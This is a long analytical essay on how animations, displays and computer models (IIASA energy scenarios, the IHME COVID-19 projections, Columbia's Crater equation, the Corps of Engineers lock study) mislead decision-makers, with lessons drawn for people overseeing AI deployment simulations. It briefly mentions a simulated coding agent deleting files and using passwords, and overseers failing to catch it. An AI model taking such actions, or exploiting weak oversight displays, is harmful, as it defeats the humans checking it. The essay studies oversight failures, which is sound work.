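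An animation's effect may also depend on its subject. Wheeler and Hartley describe experiments by Dunn, Salovey and Feigenson (2006) in which animation influenced verdicts about a plane crash but not a car crash. One explanation is that most people can already picture a car crash, so an animation adds little. If that is right, overseers could be more susceptible than jurors in traffic cases, because few people can picture what will happen when a new AI system goes into use. But familiarity can't explain everything, since animation strengthened hindsight bias about ordinary road accidents.

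### Eighty-three juries

The most realistic courtroom experiment found no effect. For *Seeing is believing; or is it?*, Bennett, Leibman and Fetter (1999) filmed a four-hour version of a real thirteen-day Indiana trial. A pizza company's truck had hit a sixteen-year-old's car after she pulled out onto a main road, leaving her with severe brain injuries. She sued the company and the state, arguing that the state had done too little about a dangerous junction.

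Her expert calculated that the truck was going 50 miles per hour on impact, and that it would have missed her by about 62 feet at 40, the speed on a warning sign. Some juries watched him demonstrate this with seven computer simulations, including one in slow motion and one from the driver's viewpoint. The other juries heard the same calculations and saw an aerial photograph and a chart. The 525 jurors were college students, mostly from business programmes, who deliberated in groups of six or seven for up to two hours.

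Juries that saw the simulations assigned 36.2% of the fault to the company and the state combined, compared with 37.3% for juries that didn't see them. The simulations were part of the injured girl's case, but they didn't detectably help her. Yet after the real trial, her lawyer interviewed the jurors and became convinced that these same simulations had been decisive.

The estimate is imprecise, even with 83 juries. Based on a calculation from the published test statistic, the true effect could be as large as about 12 percentage points in either direction. The experiment is therefore evidence against some promoters' claim that animation is a "silver bullet", but it doesn't rule out a moderate influence.

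Several things could explain why these juries reacted so differently from the students who watched clips of crashes. The simulations took up a small part of a long trial. The company's expert put the truck's speed at 30 to 35 miles per hour, so the jurors knew that the simulated speed of 50 was in dispute. They also had to persuade each other. Norris criticizes most mock-jury research for isolating one or two factors, whereas a real trial includes cross-examination, competing evidence and a judge's instructions. He also notes that mock jurors are not accountable for their decisions.

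An overseer's situation could resemble either experiment. A simulation that a committee receives with a hostile expert's report is like those in the Indiana case. Showing a two-minute clip in a slide presentation, with nobody there to dispute it, is much closer to the conditions in which animation had large effects.

The table sorts the courtroom experiments by what the researchers compared people's judgements with.

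| Case | Who judged it | Effect of animation | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway accidents | 117 undergraduates | Hindsight bias more than doubled | Estimates by people who hadn't seen the outcome |
| Fall or jump | Mock jurors | Helped or misled, depending on its content | Physical evidence |
| Murder | 238 undergraduates | Odds of acquittal about five times higher | Whether other testimony agreed |
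| Cyclist hit by SUV | 222 undergraduates | More guilty verdicts, no clear civil effect | Nothing (persuasion only) |
| Plane and car crashes | Mock jurors | Effect for the plane only | Nothing (persuasion only) |
| Truck at a junction | 83 student juries | None detected | Nothing (persuasion only) |

None of these comparisons quite tests judgements against the truth. The one involving the fall comes closest, because the position of the body made one answer more likely to be correct.

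### Why people prefer displays that serve them worse

Research on displays measures accuracy better because the tasks have right answers, such as whether an aircraft has changed course. *Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) draws on a series of studies for the US Navy in which people repeatedly preferred realistic displays and expected to do better with them, but did worse.

Their explanation is that seeing feels easy, accurate and complete, so people assume a display will be easy to read if it looks like the world. They call this misplaced faith naive realism. But the brain takes in only a small part of a scene and fills in the rest with assumptions. In one experiment, two men carrying a door walked between a pedestrian and a stranger who had asked for directions. Behind the door, a different person took the stranger's place, and most pedestrians didn't notice.

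People have little chance to learn how unreliable their perception is. For example, they consistently underestimate distances towards the back of a three-dimensional view because they assume that depth shrinks with distance at the same rate as width, when it shrinks faster. Within arm's reach, the error is too small to notice and people constantly correct it by reaching for things, but they get no such correction for a distant ship on a screen.

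Realism can also make things harder to tell apart. Navy users liked miniature three-dimensional ships and aircraft, but people identified conventional military symbols better. Realistic aircraft icons look much alike because real aircraft do, whereas designers make symbols easy to tell apart. A realistic icon can also be ambiguous. An aircraft whose nose points down the screen may be descending or flying level in a different direction.

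In experiments, people monitoring a busy display were overconfident about their ability to spot changes, and in some conditions they performed close to chance. Smallman and St. John then gave them a tool that automatically detected important changes and listed them in a table. The tool cut response times by as much as 80% and eliminated missed changes. Users had underestimated how much it would help.

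The researchers also tried an instant replay, which let people rewatch the recent past at high speed. It was worse than having no tool, because people missed new changes while watching old ones. Many participants and many of the researchers' colleagues had predicted that it would be useful.

This is good evidence of overconfidence in the strict sense, since people thought they had performed better than they had. But the tasks involved finding and locating things, which is only part of judging whether a system is dangerous. The lesson probably applies best to an overseer checking a simulated coding agent that has taken several hundred actions. A table of every file the agent deleted and every password it used would probably make the dangerous action easier to find than a replay of the agent at work, even though the replay would feel informative.

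Animation can help people remember what they are told. Norris cites research by Linda Morell in which people remembered expert testimony better two weeks later if an animation had accompanied it. This is useful if the animation is accurate, but if it isn't, people will remember the wrong thing for longer.

### Displays that show uncertainty

The choice of error bars in a display can also mislead people. A 95% confidence interval around an average shows how precisely a study estimated that average. A 95% prediction interval shows where one new person's result is likely to fall, and is usually much wider.

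Suppose 900 people use an AI adviser to fill in benefit claims and score 53 on average for accuracy, while 900 people without it score 50. In both groups, individual scores have a standard deviation of 15. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × 15 / √900, or about 1 point, on either side of each average, so the two groups look clearly separate on a chart. The 95% prediction interval extends about 29 points on either side, so the groups overlap almost completely. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random user of the adviser would outscore a random non-user only about 56% of the time.

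Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman (2020) found in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results* that participants who saw confidence intervals overestimated the effect of a treatment and were willing to pay more for it than participants who saw prediction intervals. In a second experiment, changing the scale of the axis reduced the error, but prediction intervals and animated draws reduced it more. Animated draws show one possible outcome after another, so viewers can see how often the treatment fails to help.

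Animation therefore improved judgement in this experiment. The crash animations showed a single outcome in detail, whereas the animated draws showed many outcomes in proportion to their probability. An overseer learns something about how often a simulation ends badly from watching 20 randomly chosen runs, but not from watching one polished run.

Narrow confidence intervals are easy to produce with simulated populations, because adding agents takes little compute and quadrupling their number halves the interval's width. But extra agents don't correct errors in how the language model portrays people, so an interval can become very narrow around the wrong answer.

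Quantile dotplots also show a range of outcomes. In a plot with 50 dots, each dot stands for a 2% probability. A rider can count the dots before the five-minute mark to find the chance that a bus will arrive by then. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Michael Fernandes and colleagues (2018) had people decide when to leave for a bus and rewarded them for good decisions. With 50-dot plots, people earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than with no information about uncertainty. Their decisions were also more consistent. Written statements of uncertainty helped less, and their benefit depended on which probability they gave.

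These are real improvements in decisions, which most of the courtroom experiments could not measure. But a display is only as accurate as the probabilities it shows. For example, a dotplot of the sampling error in OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking would almost certainly have had no dots near the real rate, so an overseer who read it perfectly would still have been wrong.

### Asking people for their own probabilities

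If seeing a distribution helps overseers, writing one down might help too. They would estimate how likely each possible outcome is. In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Beidi Hu and Joseph Simmons (2023) tested whether this exercise reduces overconfidence. Earlier research had suggested that it does, but Hu and Simmons thought that flaws in its methods made the results hard to interpret.

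In ten studies, participants predicted the results of sports games or other participants' preferences. Some had to assign a probability to every possible outcome. Participants then expressed their confidence through ratings, likelihood judgements or bets. Assigning these probabilities usually increased overconfidence, contrary to what Hu and Simmons had expected, apparently because it reinforced what people already believed.

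This is consistent with the results for dotplots, because a dotplot gives people external information, whereas Hu and Simmons asked people to spell out beliefs they already had. A review board could reasonably use dotplots in its briefing papers but be wary of a form that asks each member to assign a probability to every outcome. Such a form may be useful for recording members' views, but it shouldn't count as a cure for overconfidence.

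### Brain images and trivial graphs

The idea that scientific-looking pictures switch off people's critical judgement became popular partly because of two studies that have not held up well.

In *Seeing is believing* (2008), David McCabe and Alan Castel asked undergraduates to read short articles about neuroscience. The students rated an article's scientific reasoning more highly when it came with a brain image than with a bar graph or no image. The brain image didn't improve the argument, so the higher ratings looked clearly unearned.

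Robert Michael and colleagues first tried to build on this finding. When that failed, they ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people to try to replicate it. *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013) combines their data with McCabe and Castel's and concludes that a brain image has little or no influence. This estimate is much more reliable than the original.

In *Blinded with Science*, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink (2016) gave about 60 people a description of a new drug. Some also saw a simple graph that repeated information in the text. About 97% of those who saw the graph believed the drug would work, compared with 68% of those who read only the text.

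In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen (2018) reported four replications with a total of 623 online participants. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so. They also tested whether the original result could be explained by the chart helping people understand how well the drug worked. The chart seemed to improve understanding, but probably only very slightly.

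Neither set of replications tested animation or measured whether people's confidence matched their accuracy, so they don't refute the findings on hindsight bias. They are still a good reason for caution, because the original studies were plausible and easy to summarise, yet their effects became much smaller or disappeared in larger samples. The experiments on courtroom animation have been checked in this way far less.

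### Which claim survives?

The evidence does not support the general claim that realistic or scientific-looking pictures make people overconfident. A still image that has little to do with the argument seems to have almost no effect, and a well-designed display can improve decisions.

It is plausible, more narrowly, that an animation showing one version of events can make students surer that the outcome was predictable, and can persuade mock jurors of that version even if the other evidence doesn't support it. The risk is probably greatest when viewers can't check the animation and nobody offers a competing account. The null result from the 83 juries suggests that other evidence and discussion may weaken the effect, but no experiment has varied these conditions separately.

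The evidence that people overrate their ability to read realistic displays is stronger, because researchers measured people's performance directly. This problem can occur even when no one is trying to persuade the viewer. For example, an honest developer who builds a realistic replay at overseers' request could still make the overseers' decisions worse.

How any of this applies to professionals is much less certain. The courtroom experiments relied heavily on students. The newest experiment dates from 2023, and none used AI-generated video. Experience might sometimes protect people from a misleading animation, as it helped the emergency planners spot what was missing from their simulated stadium. But few overseers have comparable experience with the AI systems they are asked to approve.

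## What happened when decision-makers trusted or misread earlier models?

The courtroom experiments mostly tested students, but officials have also relied on computer models for real decisions, and outsiders have examined a few of those cases closely. People trusted a 1981 world energy study and a 2020 COVID-19 model more than the results deserved. At NASA in 2003, engineers made the opposite mistake and explained away an alarming prediction about the space shuttle Columbia. All three cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can show how people misjudge a model but not how often.

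### A fifty-year plan for the world's energy

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Over 140 of them worked on its energy study, which took more than seven years. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), describes two main scenarios for 1980 to 2030, one with high economic growth and one with low, in each of seven world regions.

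IIASA used three computer models. MEDEE-2 estimated energy demand from assumptions about population, economic growth and lifestyles. MESSAGE calculated the cheapest way to meet that demand, within limits on how fast a region could extract fuel or build power stations. IMPACT calculated how much capital, labour and material the supply would require. In IIASA's diagram of the process, each model's results fed into the next in a loop that repeated until all the results were consistent.

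*Models, Muddles and Megapolicies* (Wynne, 1983) summarizes the study's recommendations as a move to fast breeder reactors (nuclear reactors that produce more fuel than they use), large solar power stations and synthetic fuel made from coal, with construction to speed up immediately. Wolf Häfele, who led the study, called its conclusions "robust" and promoted them in many speeches. He also said the study had shaped energy discussions in several governments, although it is hard to link any particular decision to it.

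### Inputs that came out again

Bill Keepin arrived at IIASA in 1981 to study the models, and ended up trying to reproduce their results with a hand calculator. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983), he began with oil in a region made up mainly of Western Europe, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. The modellers had set ceilings in the MESSAGE model on how much oil the region could extract in each five-year period and how much it could import. Keepin assumed that the region would extract and import right up to these ceilings, using the cheapest oil first. His curves matched the scenario almost exactly. For gas and coal, he just plotted the ceilings that went into the model, and they were nearly identical to the supply figures that came out.

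Electricity took slightly more work. Keepin ranked the sources by their assumed cost and let each one grow as fast as the model allowed until supply met demand. For most sources, the modellers had set the pace with a simple rule:

*y*ₜ = γ*y*ₜ₋₁ + *g*

Here *y*ₜ is the capacity that a region adds in one period, *y*ₜ₋₁ is what it added in the previous period, and the user chooses γ and *g*. With invented values of 1.5 for γ and 1 for *g*, the additions would be 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on. The rapid growth of breeder reactors in the scenario therefore came mostly from three numbers that someone had entered: γ, *g* and the year in which construction could begin. In the high-growth scenario, Keepin's sketch agreed with the computer's results up to 2010.

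The loop between the models did little to correct these inputs. According to the study's own report, the link from the economic model back to energy demand existed only "in theory". Wynne distinguishes real iteration, in which a fixed rule uses each result to correct the next input, from rerunning a model with new inputs until the user is satisfied. Wynne says IIASA called its work iteration but mostly reran the models this way.

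Keepin's finding covers only energy supply. He took the demand for electricity and liquid fuels from IIASA's own results, so he did not show that those figures were also inputs repeated unchanged as outputs.

### A difference of three dollars

MESSAGE minimises cost, so it picks the cheaper source, however small the difference. IIASA assumed that electricity would cost $136 per kilowatt-year (one kilowatt supplied continuously for a year) from a conventional reactor and $143 from a breeder. In the high-growth scenario for the region Keepin studied, cheap uranium runs out in 2005, which raises the conventional cost to $146. The breeder is then $3, or about 2%, cheaper, and the model adds breeders as fast as its limits permit.

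The date of that switch depended on how much cheap uranium IIASA assumed. In the low-growth scenario for Latin America, cheap uranium made up 1.6% of the total supply. Keepin calculated that if the share were 8.7%, the region would build no breeders before 2030. Häfele himself said that basic information was much scarcer for uranium than for fossil fuels.

The published sensitivity analysis could not have revealed this problem. In one test, the team doubled the assumed cost of every source of electricity and found that demand would fall by only 8%. But doubling every cost leaves the cheapest source cheapest, so the test could not show how easily the choice between sources might change. A 1975 IIASA report had found that a technology's share of supply could range from zero to over 70% as its assumed costs varied. According to Keepin, the later publications did not cite it.

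### Why did people believe it?

Wynne's explanation is that a formal model makes the judgements that go into it look as if they have been checked. IIASA promised to set out the "factual basis" of the energy problem, leaving politics aside, and argued that a team of 140 scientists from many fields could not hold a one-sided view. People who accepted this had little reason to ask who had chosen the limits on breeder reactors. If the same experts had announced how many breeders they thought the world needed, governments would have known to ask for a second opinion.

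Defenders of the study told Keepin that everyone in the field already knew how little the models contributed to the scenarios. But Wynne found that the study's own publications present the models as an important source of the scenarios, and that Keepin's results surprised some other experts. In Wynne's view, the team wanted two incompatible kinds of authority. It presented the results as science that anyone could check, but defended them as the judgement of experienced practitioners when somebody did check them.

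Wynne wrote this as a companion to Keepin's paper and openly supported his work, so it is not an independent assessment. Wynne also describes the problem as common in policy modelling and not limited to IIASA.

### IIASA's reply

In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, Häfele and Rogner (1984) objected that Keepin had judged only one part of a much larger study. The model's inputs came from earlier stages, which had examined fuel resources, the climate, and how long societies take to change technologies. To set a limit on coal imports, for example, the team had to consider how much other regions would be willing to export and how much the harbours could handle. "There is nothing easier than a solved problem," they wrote, meaning that Keepin could sketch the answer only because other people had already worked out the inputs. Häfele and Rogner regarded the model as a way to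 keep a mass of figures consistent, not as a means of prediction.

Keepin had stated at the outset that he was examining only the scenarios, and he had praised other parts of the study. The reply fairly describes the effort behind the inputs, but it also concedes much of his argument, because it attributes the conclusions to expert judgement outside the model.

Häfele and Rogner had a better case against Keepin's most dramatic sensitivity test, which concerned the low-growth scenario for the United States and Canada. Keepin had raised the cost of nuclear power by 16% and the limit on coal extraction by 7%, and calculated that nuclear power would disappear by 2030. Häfele and Rogner found that the 7% was the increase in total extraction allowed over 50 years, and that Keepin's limit for 2030 was almost 40% higher than theirs. They then ran the real model with each version of the limit. The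 shares in the last two rows of the table come from the amounts of electricity they report.

| Assumptions | Coal's share of electricity in 2030 | Nuclear share |
|---|---|---|
| IIASA's original scenario | 8% | 77% |
| Keepin's calculation | 85% | 0% |
| IIASA's rerun, coal limit 7% higher | About 60% | About 25% |
| IIASA's rerun, with Keepin's actual coal limit | About 82% | About 3% |

Keepin had therefore described a large change as a small one, and nuclear power did not quite disappear. But IIASA's own rerun supports his broader point. Even with the smaller change in the coal limit, a 16% rise in cost cut nuclear power by two-thirds and increased coal-fired electricity more than sevenfold. An error of 16% is small for a 50-year estimate. Keepin notes that by 1982 the real costs of coal-fired and nuclear electricity were both more than double the values IIASA had assumed. He kept both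 of his main findings in the journal version, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin, 1984).

Häfele and Rogner also pointed out that in Keepin's first region, coal could not have replaced nuclear power, whatever it cost, because coal was already at its limit. Keepin had anticipated this kind of stability. If the limits leave almost no room for choice, changing the costs will hardly affect the results, but only because whoever set the limits has already determined the results.

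### How the scenarios turned out

The study's best defence came from Schrattenholzer (1992), a member of the original team. *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* compared the scenarios with actual energy use up to 1990 and, for later years, with a survey of other groups' projections. Total energy use in the low-growth scenario was close to the real figures up to 1990. For 2020, it was within 10% of the survey's median projection in each of three large groups of countries. The high-growth scenario was already out of date, with 2020 figures 45% to 63% above the median.

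The low-growth scenario erred most on nuclear power, which it put at least three times higher than the median projection for 2020. Schrattenholzer blames the team for assuming too readily that 1970s trends would continue. IIASA had already cut the nuclear figures heavily in a revised scenario in 1983.

These results fit Keepin's criticism quite well. The projection of total demand, which he had not challenged, was fairly accurate. The projection for nuclear power was not, and he had shown that nuclear's share depended on small differences in cost. A minister who relied on the low-growth scenario would have had a good idea of the world's total energy use but a poor idea of which sources would supply it.

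### Sixty thousand deaths

In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, published a model that projected each American state's COVID-19 deaths and its need for hospital beds and ventilators over the next four months. The team looked at how the epidemic had progressed in places the virus reached earlier, especially China and Italy, and estimated how far along a similar curve each state was. Those places had imposed strict lockdowns, so the curves already included the effects of a lockdown.

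Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response to the virus, cited the model at a press briefing on 29 March. By early April it projected about 60,000 American deaths, with the first wave ending in May. Many people took this as the number to expect. By the end of May, 107,000 people had died, and journalists had long since claimed that the model's optimistic projections had misled the government.

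In *Learning as We Go* (2020), Marchant, Samia and colleagues checked whether the next day's deaths in each state fell inside the model's 95% interval. If the intervals were well calibrated, about 5% of states would fall outside. On the first four days the team examined, between 51% and 76% did.

| Next-day prediction for | States inside the interval | Fewer deaths than the interval allowed | More deaths than the interval allowed |
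|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 17 April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 May | 45% | 47% | 8% |

Newer information did not reliably improve the forecasts. IHME's prediction intervals for 1 April contained the actual figure in 43% of states when published three days ahead, but in only 24% when published the day before.

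The perfect score on 17 April reflects much wider intervals, which IHME had introduced in a model update. Its central estimates were no more accurate than before. An interval that runs from almost no deaths to several hundred will usually contain the actual number, but it is too wide to help a hospital plan. When a major revision in early May narrowed the intervals, more than half the states fell outside them again.

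### A forecast, or a projection with a condition?

Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, argues that the critics misread the figure of 60,000. IHME stated in a heading on its website that the projections assumed "full social distancing through May 2020", which meant stay-at-home orders, closed schools, closed non-essential businesses and severe limits on travel. The model assumed that any state without these measures would adopt them within seven days, but much of the country never did. On this reading, the figure was a conditional projection, and the actual death toll can't refute it because the condition was never met. Schroeder adds that 60,000 was a reasonable estimate for a country with strict measures. Germany, with about a quarter of America's population, had about 9,000 deaths in its first wave.

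IHME itself weakened this defence. Its guide to the model used the language of "forecasting", and its director, Christopher Murray, answered critics by saying "We were willing to make a forecast". Murray also expressed surprise that most states had not imposed the measures. Schroeder acknowledges all this and thinks that IHME and its readers share the blame. (Schroeder was a visiting fellow at IHME in 2010 and has since published with Murray, but reports no contact with anyone there since the pandemic began.)

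The unmet condition explains almost none of the next-day failures. People who died on 1 April had mostly caught the virus weeks earlier, so whether their state closed its schools in April made no difference to them. Weak distancing would also have pushed deaths above the predicted intervals, but on 30 March deaths in almost half the states fell below them. Irregular reporting may account for some of the day-to-day swings, but an interval for reported deaths should allow for that, so these were failures of calibration.

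Weak distancing probably explains much of the gap between 60,000 and 107,000 deaths, but perhaps not all of it. Deaths lag infections by about three weeks, so most people who died in April had caught the virus before the seven days allowed by the early-April model ended. Yet by late April it was already clear that deaths would pass 60,000. Weak distancing is therefore a good explanation for many of the deaths in May, but it doesn't explain as well why the epidemic was already running ahead of the projection in April.

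The two papers also concern different versions of the model. The worst results that Marchant and colleagues report are from before 4 April, while Schroeder defends the version that was online on 8 April, after the intervals had widened. An official could therefore accept both arguments and conclude that the early model's intervals were too narrow and that the public later misread its headline figure.

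On either reading, the White House misused the model. It cited the projections to support a short extension of distancing, which was far less than the model assumed. Schroeder points out that different decisions need different kinds of prediction. A hospital ordering ventilators needs a forecast of how many patients will come. An official deciding whether to close schools needs to compare what would happen with and without closures, and the early IHME model covered only the strictest option. People who understood this would have found the projection of 60,000 deaths much more alarming, because it was roughly the best the country could hope for.

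### A piece of foam

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers had about two weeks to work out whether the crew could return safely. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs their work almost day by day.

Analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, turned to a program called Crater, which estimates how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. It consists of one equation:

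*p* = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d* × ρ^0.27 × (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) ÷ (*S*^(1/4) × τ^(1/6))

Here *p* is the depth of the hole. *L*, *d* and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, *V* is the part of its speed that drives it into the tile, and *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. *S* and τ are the tile's strength and density. If the debris's length and diameter both double, so does the predicted depth.

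Engineers had checked the equation by firing small projectiles at single tiles. They never tried large ones, because they did not believe anything so big could hit the shuttle.

| | Range in which engineers had validated Crater | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
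| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam's shape, density and speed were within the tested range, but its volume was 400 times too large. Before this flight, engineers had normally used Crater to judge whether small debris, usually ice on the fuel tank, would endanger a launch. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam.

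### The warnings that engineers argued away

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. If that was right, hot gas could reach the shuttle's aluminium frame and burn through it during re-entry. The engineers discounted the result because Crater had predicted deeper holes in tests with small projectiles than the projectiles made. The equation also did not account for the dense bottom layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest. They concluded that the foam had not got through the tiles.

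Both reasons were sensible, but the first was based on small projectiles, and Crater was doubtful in this case because the projectile was 400 times larger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board says the program's precision is unknown outside its validated limits. Nobody could tell whether it would overestimate or underestimate the damage.

A separate calculation covered the front edge of the wing, which had panels of reinforced carbon instead of tiles. Engineers had calibrated it in 1984 with pieces of ice. It indicated that debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees, and on one possible path the foam would have struck at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that it would not penetrate even at that angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this judgment, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

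The foam had opened the fatal breach in one of those panels, close to panel eight on the leading edge. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air came in through the breach and melted the wing's structure from inside. All seven astronauts died. Crater's results had pointed to burn-through beneath the tiles, so they didn't correctly predict the accident. The calculation for the leading edge came closer, and the engineers had discounted that as well.

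Mission managers heard very little of this. On 24 January, Don McCormack, who ran the engineering support room, told them that there might be significant tile damage but that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. He also mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size and where it had hit. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, took this to mean that the flight was safe and that the tiles would need repairs after landing. The board found that nobody had fully presented the assumptions behind the leading-edge analysis. The official minutes did not mention the foam.

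The engineers have a partial defence. They knew how uncertain their calculations were and wanted photographs of the wing from military telescopes or satellites. The board counted three requests for such images. NASA asked the Defense Department to start preparing to take them, but withdrew the request within 90 minutes, after Ham had asked around and found nobody who would call the images a requirement. Foam had damaged tiles on earlier flights without endangering the crew. Hindsight bias also makes the engineers' reasoning look worse.

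Even so, both of their adjustments made the findings more reassuring. On the day after launch, before any analysis had begun, managers had already shared their belief that the strike was harmless. Bad news also reached fewer people. Robert Daugherty, a NASA engineer, simulated landings with two flat tyres in case the foam had damaged the landing gear. His favourable results went to a wide group of engineers, but the most unfavourable went only to managers at his own centre and a few selected colleagues.

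Overseers can therefore dismiss an unwelcome simulation for reasons as weak as those for which they might accept a welcome one. Crater's result was poor evidence that the shuttle was doomed, but the model's unreliability was a reason to inspect the shuttle, not to assume it was safe. A photograph might have shown damage to the tiles or the panels.

### Could anyone find the same errors in an AI-generated simulation?

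People can give a model's limitations too little weight even when nobody has rigged the model. In all three cases, someone had recorded an important limitation, but it carried little weight when people drew conclusions. IIASA had its own early sensitivity tests, IHME put its main assumption at the top of a web page, and NASA's contractors knew the size of the debris they had fired at the tiles.

Critics could find these limitations because the models were fairly easy to inspect. Keepin had IIASA's tables of inputs, and Marchant and colleagues needed only the published intervals and a count of deaths. Wynne quotes Martin Greenberger, an expert on policy modelling, who wanted modellers to replace "black boxes" with "open boxes" whose workings a policymaker could follow at least in outline. But Crater was about as open as a model can be, and Columbia was still lost, so openness helps only if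 people act on what they can see.

Deployment simulations are still partly open in this sense. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that their method depends mainly on usage staying much the same, and they can score their predictions within weeks. An overseer who relied on the method for a system that can take substantially new kinds of action would be using it where that condition may not hold, much as NASA used Crater outside the range of its test data.

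Simulated people and AI-written scenarios are much harder to inspect than IIASA's models. Both those models and GPT-4's stories about the European labelling law presented an assumption as a result. Keepin could point to a number in a table and ask who had chosen it, but nobody typed in GPT-4's assumption that people heed labels.

A language model also has no equivalent of Crater's table of limits. Columbia's engineers could see that the foam was three times wider than anything in the validated range, but nobody can measure how far a frightened crowd in a stadium lies outside what GPT-4.1 learned in training. Crater produced only a depth, so the engineers had to think of their own reasons to disbelieve it. A language model would have generated such reasons on request.

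## How have models and tests been gamed to win approval?

The energy scenarios, the COVID-19 projections and the foam calculation misled people without anyone having to cheat. In other cases, people who wanted approval interfered with the result. Officers of the US Army Corps of Engineers changed an assumption in a model of river traffic, which made longer locks look worth building. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met the emissions limit in the laboratory but not on the road. Promoters of railway lines have forecast far more passengers than turned up, although it is much harder to say how much of the difference was due to cheating.

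### What would a shipper do instead?

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers builds and runs locks on American rivers, and Congress funds such projects only if their benefits exceed their costs. Most locks on the upper Mississippi are 600 feet long. A typical tow, 15 barges lashed together and pushed by one boat, is nearly twice that length, so it has to go through in two halves. The Corps spent more than a decade and about $50 million studying whether to lengthen some of the locks. Donald Sweeney, a Corps economist, ran the economic part of the study until 1998.

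Longer locks are valuable because they prevent delays, so their value depends on how many barges would otherwise be queuing and on how shippers would respond as queues made barges more expensive. In a February 2000 affidavit, printed in a U.S. Senate hearing record, Sweeney explained that earlier Corps studies had assumed shippers would send the same quantity by barge however much the price rose. But an Iowa grain merchant can use the railway instead, or sell to a local ethanol plant or hog feedlot. Sweeney wrote that ignoring these alternatives could overstate a project's benefits tenfold.

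His team's model, ESSENCE, was the first at the Corps to include them. The National Research Council's *Inland Navigation System Planning* (2001), a review that the Defense Department requested, gives its central equation:

*Q* = *Q*₀ × [(*R* − *y*) / (*R* − *W*₀)]^*N*

Here *Q* is the tonnage that goes by barge at price *y*, and *Q*₀ is the tonnage that would go at the original price, *W*₀. *R* is the price of the best alternative, and nobody would use a barge if barge transport were priced at *R*. *N* determines how readily shippers stop using barges as the price rises.

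If shipping by barge costs $9 a ton, the alternative costs $15, and congestion raises the barge price to $11, the fraction in brackets is 4/6. The last column of the table shows the average amount above $9 that shippers would be willing to pay, which is (*R* − *W*₀) / (*N* + 1).

| *N* | Traffic still on the river at $11 | Average extra that shippers would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the Corps' old assumption) | 100% | $6.00 |
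| 1.2 | 61% | $2.73 |
| 1.5 | 54% | $2.40 |
| 2.0 | 44% | $2.00 |

A lower *N* strengthens the case for longer locks because more barges stay in the queue and the model assigns a higher value to each ton of river traffic.

### From 2.0 to 1.2

Sweeney's team set *N* for grain at 2.0, based on a geometrical argument. If farms surround a loading point evenly and the cost of reaching it is proportional to distance, the river draws its grain from a circle. Cheaper barge shipping widens the circle, and its area grows with the square of its radius. With this value, the costs of longer locks were well above the benefits throughout the 50-year study period. In August 1998, outside agricultural economists told the Corps that *N* was probably between 1 and 2. A panel of Corps economists compromised on 1.5, and longer locks still failed the cost-benefit test.

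By then Sweeney's superiors had taken control of the economic work away from him. His affidavit quotes a message from September 1998 in which the study's manager passed on guidance from Major General Russell Fuhrman, the Corps' director of civil works. If the model did not capture the need for improvements, the message said, "we have to figure out some other way to do it". Richard Manguno, the economist who took over from Sweeney, ran the model many more times and in April 1999 still found that only small measures, such as mooring buoys and longer guide walls, were justified.

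The following month, Colonel James Mudd, the officer responsible for the study, told Manguno to use 1.2. Mudd had divided Iowa into three bands. He gave *N* a value of 1.0 near the river, 1.5 in the middle of the state and 2.0 in the west, then averaged these values, weighted by how much grain each band sent to the river. The study applied the result to grain from every state in the region.

Officials made three other changes in 1999. Tow operators can speed up a lock by pulling out the first half of each other's tows, which saves about 20 minutes. The model had predicted that they would do this for more than half of passages at congested locks, but study managers capped the share at 5%. They also cut the allowance for construction overruns from 35% to 25%. Engineers had previously reported that longer locks would save nothing on repairs to the old ones, but now they found large savings.

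By November 1999, the estimated net benefit of extending five locks was $8.7 million a year, of which $7.1 million was repair savings. For seven locks it was $11.0 million, but subtracting the first estimate of damage to the wider river environment, $10.5 million a year, left about $0.5 million. These figures reflect all four changes, and Sweeney gives no separate figure for *N*. He argued that reversing any one of the four would have made the lock extensions fail again. Even with all four changes, the best option in the model was to start construction no earlier than 2011.

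### Was Colonel Mudd cheating?

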